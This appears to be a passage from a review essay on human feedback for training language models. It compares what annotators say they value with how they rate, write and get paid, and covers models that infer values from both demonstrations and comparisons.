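To find out whether people reward the qualities they say matter to them, Chen and colleagues compared participants' survey answers with their ratings, both from the original PRISM data. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

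The researchers measured 12 features of each answer's text. They designed seven to stand for the qualities in the survey and added five that the survey had not mentioned, such as length. They then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's score compared with other answers to the same prompt:

score = conversation average + Σ (β_k + γ_k S_k) x_k + model + screen position + error

Here x_k is how much of feature k the answer has, β_k is the average weight people give the feature (a regression weight, not the rationality coefficient), and S_k is how important the participant said the matching quality was relative to the other qualities. If people reward what they say they value, γ_k should be positive.

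The average γ across the seven qualities was 0.09 points, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.25, so people who said a quality mattered more to them gave no detectable extra weight to the feature meant to represent it. Length had the largest effect of any feature, although it did not appear in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. The models were told to stay under 50 words and the median answer had 57, so this is a preference for longer answers among very short ones. Refusals or disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points per standard deviation.

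The text features were too crude to show whether people know what they value. For factuality, for example, Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, but these counts had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. The researchers then calculated how factual, creative or safe other participants had found each of the 21 models' answers on average, and used those averages in place of the text features. The average γ rose to 0.93. People who cared more about factuality gave higher scores to models that other participants considered factual. When the researchers mismatched the qualities, pairing the importance of factuality with perceived creativity, for example, the average fell to −0.06, so the link was specific to each quality.

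Stated priorities thus seem to describe qualities that people perceive in answers, even if those priorities don't identify the words or formatting that create the impression. Part of the improvement may come from averaging other people's perceptions, which makes them a less noisy measure than a count of capital letters. The averages for different qualities are also hard to tell apart, because when people found a model factual, they usually found it helpful and creative too.

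More concrete statements were more informative about the text participants rewarded. Among participants who had asked for shorter or longer answers in written comments on other conversations, those who leaned towards asking for shorter ones gave length less weight in their scores. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably do better to ask about length than about helpfulness. But the gain in predicting preferences was tiny. A model that used no personal information put 65.8 per cent of pairs in the right order. Adding participants' comments raised that by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. A better model of shared preferences raised it by 1.11 points.

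People's general statements are fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Showing people their own words encourages agreement, and 46.8 per cent made edits when given the chance, but most of the edits were small. The descriptions held up even though the share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent in the meantime.

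Giving a model such a description did not help it much. PRISM-X compared a generic model with three variants of it. One had a profile of the participant in its prompt, one was trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and one was trained on those and on the individual's own ratings. After a single answer from each, participants preferred the individually trained model in 31.8 per cent of trials, the pooled one in 28.5, the generic one in 22.0 and the one with the profile in 17.7. Half the profiles contained only demographic facts, and these did worst, averaging 52 out of 100. The fuller profiles, which drew on participants' own statements and past ratings, averaged 59, almost exactly the average implied for the generic model.

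Length explains much of this result. Models with profiles wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained on ratings. After adjustment for length, the profiles no longer significantly affected which model participants picked or ranked first. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a fairly small model uses a profile than of whether the profile was true. Participants liked the idea of stating their preferences, and found it more acceptable than having a model infer them from their personality or chat history.

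*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they looked for, such as rich characters or original style. Each person then chose between 100 pairs of 150-word passages. Models trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the rest with 75.8 per cent accuracy. Models that also used the survey answers were not clearly more accurate than those trained on one person's choices alone.

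The 75.8 per cent is probably too high. Chung and colleagues tested each model on only ten pairs at a time and kept the version that scored best on those pairs, so some lucky guesses were counted as accuracy. The survey was also at a disadvantage, because a 150-word extract has little room for a gripping plot and a reader who values plot above all has few chances to show it.

Perhaps people reward some things that nobody could put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, examined 2.8 million texts that people had judged in the ordinary course of things, for example by voting for stories or accepting academic papers. They used algorithms to search for criteria that predicted these judgments, such as "no stumbles read aloud", and had a language model score every text on them. They also trained a model directly on the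 texts and the judgments. To compare the two, they used the AUC, the probability of ranking a text that people had rewarded above one they had not, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The share of the predictable preference that words could capture is then

(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories on a Reddit forum, this share was (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5), or 57 per cent. Criteria captured at least 85 per cent in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 100 per cent for expert-curated lists of the best stories. They also did surprisingly well on jokes.

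The algorithms chose these criteria because they predicted the judgments, so people's descriptions of their own tastes would probably predict them less well. The full model may also have learned influences on votes unrelated to taste, although Spangher and colleagues removed those they could find. Two people who looked at the texts where the criteria fell furthest behind the full model mostly noticed clear writing, novelty and a surprise or twist. These qualities are hard to define, so a writer could sincerely say they value originality without giving a model much guidance.

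### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these comparisons assume that a rating expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

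The researchers call an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude, and a view made up on the spot a constructed preference. They distinguish both from genuine preferences and from measurement artefacts, which come from problems with the task, such as a misread question.

In the most striking example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person had given the same model's identical reply scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

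Some of these swings could also have come from people with stable preferences. PRISM participants usually scored an answer alongside others, so the same plain greeting may deserve a high score next to a garbled reply and a low score next to a warmer greeting. The researchers classified each case by its content, quality and scores, but not by the other answers shown. If the other answers explain the swings, participants were making relative judgments on a scale that looked absolute, and asking them to compare answers would have recorded those judgments more accurately.

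Ratings also changed a lot with wording. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7 per cent of cases the same person's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. The participant may have found the second request harder to understand, in which case the difference would reflect a lack of knowledge more than a lack of values.

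The finding that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts comes from the same dataset but uses a different measure of inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of that person's ratings across randomly chosen prompts. They counted people with a high ratio as inconsistent.

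This measure can penalise careful judgment. Suppose one person rates every prompt about self-harm as dangerous, while another gives low ratings to research questions and high ratings to requests for instructions. Only the first person would count as consistent, although the second has read the prompts more closely. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so ratings should vary within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings on average. They interpret this as a bias among inconsistent annotators, but it could equally reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge by detail.

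The figure of 18.6 per cent may be too high. The paper's detailed account describes simulated panels of five annotators. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The published figure seems to count both groups, which together make 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. Li and colleagues had also favoured borderline prompts, on which a small shift in ratings is enough to change the majority.

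The general challenge still holds despite these objections, because repeated ratings do sometimes differ greatly, and a single rating doesn't show whether a repeat would differ. This weakens any claim that a particular gap reveals a conflict of values. An annotator who says that answers should be concise and then prefers a long one may hold both of these conflicting preferences, only one of them, or neither.

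Part of this challenge does not apply to demonstrations. It is hard to write a relevant answer without reading the prompt, so carelessness tends to show in a demonstration, whereas a careless click looks the same as a considered one. Lacking an opinion also does less damage in a demonstration. Someone with no view about greetings will probably write an ordinary one, which a model can copy without harm, but their ratings of greetings could fall anywhere on the scale.

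But writers also have to make many choices they have no view on, such as whether to use a list or add a second caveat. They make these choices out of habit, and the model then imitates the habit. The students in Basu and colleagues' study drove out of habit too, and about half could not recognize their own driving style when they experienced it as passengers.

Researchers could check demonstrations the way Ghafouri and colleagues propose to check ratings, by asking people to answer the same prompt again a week later or under an equivalent instruction. PRISM and PluriHarms don't allow this check because their participants did not write model answers. Repetition would show which features a writer uses reliably, but those features may only be habits. To find out whether the writer wants a feature, researchers would have to show them the text with and without it, which would produce a comparison,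 or ask them about it directly, which would produce a stated principle.

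## How pay, time and instructions shape each kind of data

Most annotators write and judge for money, following someone else's instructions. Even if an annotator brings the same values to both tasks, pay and instructions can affect the writing and the judgments differently.

### Pay by the item

Writing is slow and expensive to check. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $1 to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words. They estimated that a summary would take about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. A worker who stops after two minutes earns $30 an hour, and one who pastes in a chatbot's summary after one minute earns $60. An employer would have to compare each summary with its abstract to notice the difference.

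A comparison takes less time and leaves nothing to inspect except a click. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who judges properly in a share η of cases and clicks at random in the rest. If careful raters would pick the longer answer 70 per cent of the time and η is 0.8, the data will show

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.66. Random clicking weakens a preference without reversing it, whereas rushed writing changes the text in a particular direction, usually by making it shorter. However, the model underestimates the distortion from hurried raters if they rely on a shortcut such as length instead of clicking at random.

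In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses for good work can raise quality, but only on tasks where extra effort makes a difference, such as proofreading. A bonus might therefore do more for writing, which nearly always improves with another draft, than for a choice between two almost equal answers. But bonuses for writing are harder to award, because scoring an answer to an open question is much harder than counting the errors a proofreader has caught.

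### Text that annotators borrow from a model

Veselovsky and colleagues collected 46 summaries of abstracts from workers in June 2023 and ran them through a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It labelled 33 to 46 per cent of them as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written.

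Later measurements of AI use differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They looked for repeated copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. They suspected 8 per cent of participants of using it on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in the same period to estimate that about 9 per cent submitted AI-assisted or otherwise outsourced answers.

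AI agents can now complete a whole survey on their own. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests to detect them, which only 2.4 per cent of people failed when they took the survey in person. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures matter mainly for interpreting older data.

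Nearly all these participants were answering surveys, and AI companies may vet and supervise their annotators more closely. Still, anyone paid by the number of answers has the same incentive to borrow text, and researchers do not always remove such text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 said they had seen answers written by a language model, and six of those 44 had kept some of the answers without any special treatment.

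A borrowed answer shows at most that the annotator found a model's text acceptable, which makes it closer to a judgment than to a demonstration. Borrowing also hides the gap. Suppose readers prefer a model's texts to genuinely human ones 65 per cent of the time, but a third of the "human" texts come from a similar model, against which the rate would be 50 per cent. The measured preference rate is then

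⅔ × 65% + ⅓ × 50% = 60%

Stopping workers from using language models can make their writing worse. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 720 Prolific workers a similar summarising task. Asking them not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying, cut estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. However, the request also lowered the share of essential keywords by 6.2 per cent in the summaries that the classifier considered human. The machine-written summaries were more alike but kept more of the keywords (40.1 per cent, against 31.2 for the human ones). They may therefore suit a developer who wants good summaries, but not one who wants to know how people summarise.

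Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk. By their estimate, at least 27.5 per cent of this group may still have used a language model, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question asking for an explanation. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work better on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin suspected nobody in a group of 50 they had asked.

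Their survey also gives a rare hint of how the same people behave when they write answers and when they choose them from a list. Participants suspected of using a language model answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly only 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.9 per cent for everyone else. The leading chatbots all answered it correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used a chatbot for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. If so, the same wish to save effort produced fluent text in one task and unreliable answers in the other. However, most of the suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk, where data quality was poor in other ways too.

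### Pay for agreement

Employers can check comparisons cheaply by seeing whether raters agree. Suppose they pay a bonus of 10 cents for matching another rater. A rater who prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 70 per cent of other raters to pick the longer one can expect an average bonus of 3 cents for choosing honestly and 7 cents for choosing the longer answer.

If half of the raters who prefer the shorter answer pick the longer one because it pays better, the longer answer's share rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and its lead in the Bradley–Terry formula doubles from 0.85 to 1.73. Agreement between two random raters also rises, from 58 to about 75 per cent. An employer who measures quality by agreement would think the data had improved.

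This kind of bonus barely applies to demonstrations, because two people almost never write the same answer. Writers instead have to satisfy whoever reviews their work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT. The company scored the demonstrations that candidates wrote in response to sensitive prompts and used 75 per cent agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off, so agreeing helped candidates get the job. Such screening probably narrows the gap, since it selects people who write and judge as the researchers would.

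Another common check is to mix in golden questions, for which the employer already knows the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. For comparisons, they propose using the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, people who got all the golden questions right did better on the remaining pairs than people who missed one. Obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", showed a smaller difference.

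The experiment shows that golden questions can identify careful annotators, but not that paying for correct answers makes anyone more careful. Golden questions may also bias new data toward earlier raters' preferences. If the reward model learned from raters who liked long answers, some of its most confident choices may be long answers, and new annotators would have to share that preference to pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the questions, which would help only if the experts notice the pattern. Their theory also covers writing, assuming the employer can score an answer's quality, but they did not test it on writers.

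### Payment rules that try to reward honesty

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare raters with each other without rewarding them for guessing the majority. In a simple version, based on a 2013 proposal by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, a rater gains 10 cents for matching another rater's choice on the same pair, and loses 10 cents if the choice also matches what that other rater chose on a different pair. On average the rater earns

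10 cents × [P(match on the same pair) − P(match on a different pair)]

The deduction cancels the agreement two people would reach without reading anything. Suppose honest raters pick the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs, and agree on the same pair 73 per cent of the time, as WebGPT's annotators did. Their choices on different pairs would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, and the difference of 15 percentage points earns an honest rater 1.5 cents per pair. Someone who always picks the longer answer earns nothing, because they match honest raters 70 per cent of the time whether the pairs are the same or different.

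This result depends on how the employer records the choices. If the longer answer appears on the left half the time and the employer records only "left" or "right", choices on different pairs match 50 per cent of the time whatever the raters do.

| Average pay per pair | Choices recorded as "longer" or "shorter" | Choices recorded as "left" or "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges honestly | 1.5 cents | 2.3 cents |
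| Everyone picks the longer answer | 0 cents | 5 cents |

When choices are recorded as left or right, raters earn more than twice as much if they all choose by length than if they judge honestly. The payment rule protects only against shortcuts the employer has thought to record, so raters could coordinate on any other visible feature, such as a bulleted list.

Peer prediction also assumes that a rater's own preference is a sign of what others will choose. In the earlier example, the rater prefers the shorter answer and expects 30 per cent of others to agree. If other raters pick the shorter answer in only 20 per cent of pairs overall, the rater can expect to earn 10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 1 cent from an honest choice. If they pick it in 40 per cent of pairs, the rater can expect to lose 1 cent by being honest and gain 1 cent by being dishonest. People who know that their tastes differ from the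 majority's can therefore still profit from hiding them. This may matter little for factual questions with a shared answer, but it is a serious weakness in a method for learning what different people value.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues likewise object that existing checks work poorly when raters have good reasons to disagree. They propose showing raters some pairs twice and paying them for consistency. Suppose a careful rater and an expert would each choose answer A over answer B 75 per cent of the time. They would agree with each other 62.5 per cent of the time, and a rater who is careful in only 80 per cent of cases would agree with the expert 60 per cent of the time. Detecting that 2.5-point difference would take a great many checks. The researchers estimate that expert checks would need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator on three of four real datasets. With repeated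 pairs, if a careful rater repeats their own choice 90 per cent of the time, the less careful one does so 82 per cent of the time, and this 8-point difference is much easier to detect.

The researchers also prove that, as the number of checked items grows, paying in proportion to the measured score beats a single bonus for passing a threshold. With the single bonus, annotators can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass.

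These results depend on the assumption that careless raters click at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent and hardly has to read, so a consistency bonus would pay them more than a thoughtful rater who sometimes changes their mind. The bonus removes the pressure to follow the majority, but raters can still use any shortcut they apply consistently.

### How the wording of a task changes the answers

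Instructions can change people's choices even when their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, the researchers knew what each person was supposed to value.

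Even with known values, people can sensibly compare two paths in more than one way. They can add up the points earned so far, or they can measure how far each path departs from the best possible play, which the researchers call regret. A path that stops for a coin may have more points so far, while a path that heads straight for the destination has less regret. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

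Displaying either quantity beside the paths, or training people to calculate it, shifted their choices towards it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" rather than "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards points so far, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Each version of the question had only nine participants. In a variant of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to draw attention to where each path would lead instead moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

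Participants trained to add up points followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what such choices can reveal about the underlying rewards.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge the same answers in two formats. The annotators scored answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between them in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The preference implied by an annotator's two scores matched that annotator's direct choice 60 per cent of the time, counting "no preference" as an option. Two different annotators comparing the same pair agreed about as often, 59 per cent of the time.

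Direct contradictions were rarer. In 88 per cent of cases, the two preferences matched or at least one was a tie. No annotator repeated the task in the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from ordinary inconsistency, which can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices only 68 per cent of the time after three days. Both formats involved judging, so the results don't show how far the same annotators' writing would have departed from their judgments.

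### When a guideline replaces the annotator's values

In the vehicle game, a guideline could only change how people expressed a goal they had already learned. An annotator told to "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct" may already have wanted to reward brevity and be glad of a clear rule. Another may prefer the longer answer but choose the shorter one because the job requires it. Their data will look identical, even though the guideline clarified only the first annotator's values.

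According to Coyne, how much this matters depends on the annotators' role. If they are applying the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, the guideline is meant to replace their values with the developer's. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT this way, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. If annotators are supplying evidence about facts or their community's views, a guideline should help them report it accurately without suggesting the answer. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, the developer should not correct their choices.

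Many projects mix these roles. Anthropic let its early annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement with its researchers. But it also discussed hard cases with them in an ongoing chat channel, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent judgment. Annotators told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may differ in whether they apply company policy, public opinion or their own standards.

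Developers could find out how much a guideline replaces annotators' own preferences by asking them, on a sample of pairs, which response they prefer and which one the guideline requires. Even their stated preferences may depend on how they think their choices will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms.

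A guideline may also change judgments more than writing, because it takes less effort for a judge to follow. A judge can apply "prefer answers that cite sources" at a glance, while following "cite your sources" can take a writer several minutes of searching. If both groups are paid by the item, judges would then reward sources far more often than writers supply them, even though both groups read the same rule and neither chose it.

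### Which task each incentive distorts more

Paying by the item probably distorts demonstrations more than comparisons. It leads annotators to write shorter demonstrations or fill them with a model's prose, and collecting more demonstrations corrects neither problem. Random clicking does less damage to comparisons, because enough labels still show which answer people prefer. Bonuses for agreement do more harm to comparisons, where they can turn a modest majority into a near-consensus. It is harder to say which kind of data guidelines affect more, because annotators can follow a guideline more easily when judging, but it influences every sentence when they write.

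This ranking is an inference from separate studies. The studies of borrowed text did not vary pay, and the work on paying preference annotators is mostly theoretical and tested only judging. No published experiment seems to have had the same people write and judge answers to the same prompts while varying how they were paid for each task. If the gap shrank in such an experiment when writers were paid for their time and judges had no reason to agree, the terms of the job would explain part of it.

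## Inferring one set of values from both kinds of data

An annotator who writes a short answer and then prefers a long one gives two pieces of evidence that seem to conflict. To infer one set of values from both, a developer needs a model of how writing and choosing each depend on those values, and how often each goes wrong. Robotics researchers have developed such a model, and most experiments with it involve robots, simulated cars and simple games.

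### Writing and judging as noisy choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. It assumes that the person tends to choose what they value most but sometimes makes mistakes. The options in a comparison are the two outputs shown, while the options in a demonstration are all the outputs the person could have produced, which nobody lists.

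Let r(y) be how much the annotator values answer y. The probability that they write it is

P(write y) = e^(β r(y)) / Σ e^(β r(y′))

where the sum runs over every answer y′ they could have written. The probability that they prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(prefer y₁ to y₂) = e^(β r(y₁)) / (e^(β r(y₁)) + e^(β r(y₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β added. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably a person's acts follow their values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best option. If one of two answers is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks it 62 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 2.

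Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining a person who settles for a good enough option. Many patterns of choice would give such a person the same average value, and the formula describes the most random of them. Someone who settles for a lower average value has a lower β.

The developer combines several acts by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of act, and then updates beliefs about r by Bayes' rule. Only the ratio between the β for writing and the β for judging matters, because doubling every value and halving both coefficients would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying assumes that errors in one act are independent of errors in the others. An annotator who misreads the prompt may write the wrong answer and then prefer the wrong answer for the same reason, and multiplying would count that one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

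Stated principles fit the same scheme. When someone tells a robot to avoid the rug, they choose that instruction from all the things they could have said, and the instruction's value is the average value of the behaviours that would obey it. A robot can then also learn from what the person did not say. It could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Likewise, an annotator who asks for short answers presumably does not want empty ones.

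### A person who writes one reply and prefers another

Suppose a developer has two hypotheses about how much a person values replies A, B and C. Under the first, the replies are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the person. Under the second, they are worth 2, 3 and 0. The developer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The person then writes B, but picks A over B in a comparison.

With β = 1 for both acts, someone who values A most would write B 26 per cent of the time, and someone who values B most would write it 71 per cent of the time. The demonstration therefore favours B by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The comparison favours A by exactly the same factor, because someone who values A most would pick A 73 per cent of the time, and someone who values B most would pick it 27 per cent of the time. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the developer learns nothing about which reply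 the person values most.

If people judge more reliably than they write, the comparison should count for more than the demonstration. With β = 0.5 for writing and 2 for judging, the demonstration favours B by a factor of 1.6, while the comparison favours A by a factor of 7.4. The odds are now about 4.5 to 1 that the person values A most.

| Assumptions | Chance that the person values A most |
|---|---|
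| β = 1 for writing and judging | 50% |
| β = 0.5 for writing, 2 for judging | 82% |
| The same, but judges add one unit to A for its length | 54% |
| β = 0.5 and 2, no bonus for length, but the person could not have written A | 87% |

The third row adds a systematic bias. If judges give A an extra unit because it is longer, someone who values A most sees the replies as worth 4 and 2, and picks A 98 per cent of the time. Someone who values B most sees both as worth 3, and picks A half the time. A choice of A is now only about twice as likely to come from someone who values A most, and the demonstration nearly offsets that evidence.

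The last row changes the set of options. If the person lacked the skill to write A, then writing B only shows that they preferred it to C, which both hypotheses predict. Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer who can't see which options a person had, and guesses wrong, may infer the wrong values.

The number of options also matters. Suppose an annotator could write one excellent reply worth 3 or any of 100 ordinary replies worth 1 each, with β = 1 for both writing and choosing. They will write an ordinary reply 93 per cent of the time, yet pick the excellent reply over an ordinary one 88 per cent of the time. Their values and reliability are the same in both tasks, but they have 100 ordinary replies to choose from when writing and only one when comparing. This could explain some of the gap between what people produce and what they reward.

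Taken literally, though, the formula wrongly predicts that annotators will write long answers. There are far more possible long answers than short ones, so an unreliable writer choosing among all of them would usually write a long one, but InstructGPT's annotators wrote briefly. A realistic set of options has to leave out texts that the writer would never consider or have time to finish.

### Measuring how reliable each act is

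Researchers often set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind. They had seven people play a game on a grid of coloured squares. Each colour earned or lost a set number of points, and reaching the far corner earned 250. The researchers chose the points, so they knew what each player was supposed to value. Under each of five scoring schemes, every player steered a marker across the grid five times and compared five pairs of ready-made paths.

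The researchers deliberately made steering hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the player did nothing. When comparing paths, players had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. To test the method, the researchers estimated β from a player's choices under four of the schemes, then used it to infer the fifth scheme from that player's behaviour.

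For demonstrations, using the estimated β led to significantly better inferences than using β = 1 (p = 0.02). For comparisons, it made no significant difference (p = 0.34), because players judged almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials used in these tests came from only seven players, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The study still shows that the same people can be much less reliable at one task than at the other, but the size of the difference depends on how the researchers designed the controls.

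In a simulation of a larger imbalance, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. With two options one unit apart, a person with β = 10 would almost never choose the worse one, while a person with β = 0.1 would choose it nearly half the time. The researchers chose these numbers to test the method, not to estimate how reliable people are, and a β for writing career advice could not be estimated from a grid game.

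Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The three-reply example shows why. Suppose the person values A most but writes B by mistake. A developer who assumes β = 0.5 for writing will give a 38 per cent probability to the person valuing A most, while one who assumes β = 5 will give it less than 1 per cent and will need a lot more evidence to correct the error. If the person instead writes A, the developer who assumes β = 0.5 will give the correct answer 62 per cent, which is too cautious but still favours A. Ghosal and colleagues proved more generally that the probability of a mistake under the person's true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

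A low β is therefore a safer guess when a developer has only one kind of data. It is less safe with two kinds, because underestimating the reliability of comparisons gives demonstrations too much influence. In the simulation with β at 10 and 0.1, using the correct β values mattered most for deciding which kind of feedback to request. A program that assumed β = 1 throughout did not identify comparisons as the kind to request.

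### Which kind of data to collect first

A demonstration can convey more information than a comparison because it rules out more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that contains a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one across it, and both paths reach the goal, the robot learns only how the person feels about the rug. A demonstration of the same path also shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, since they could have gone elsewhere. In their test environments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate.

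*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a system that uses the same order. It represents a person's values as weights on features, such as distance from an obstacle. Demonstrations narrow down the plausible weights, and the person then compares pairs of paths that the system generates to narrow them further. The system uses a separate β for each kind of feedback. In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm.

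Starting with three demonstrations instead of one made the results worse for the robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce. Poor demonstrations had led the system to assign high probability to the wrong weights, as expected when the assumed β is too high.

In a study with a real robot arm, 15 people trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the version trained on both kinds of data did the task better and were more willing to use it again (p = 0.02 for both), but did not find it easier to use. Many had struggled with the controls, and some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal. The study did not include a robot trained only on comparisons, or one trained on comparisons first, so it is stronger evidence for using both kinds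 of data than for starting with demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the best order depends on β. When simulated people were equally reliable at both tasks, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β. In a small worked example, the switch came at a β of about 1. An unreliable demonstrator may choose any of many mediocre options, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options that differ in a revealing way. But a comparison is uninformative if the two options differ only in something the person does not care about, which is more likely when there are many things they might care about.

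The switching point depends on the scale of the values and the options available, so it would not carry over to text. The general lesson for annotation is that a developer who knows nothing about what people want from a new kind of answer can learn a lot from a few demonstrations if the writers are competent. If they are not, comparisons may be the better place to start.

One version of DemPref could also measure the gap directly. The person ranks their own demonstration alongside two new paths. If they rank a new path first, that path replaces the demonstration in the next round. In simulation, this helped most when the original demonstration was poor. Röttger and colleagues gave writers a similar choice between their own paragraph and a model's.

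### Errors that a single number cannot describe

A single β treats every mistake as random and equally likely for every question. Reliability probably varies, since an annotator may write well about cooking and badly about tax law. A model of human planning covered by MIT News produced results that matched measures of chess players' skill and of task difficulty. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a β that depends on the situation, but its results are only preliminary.

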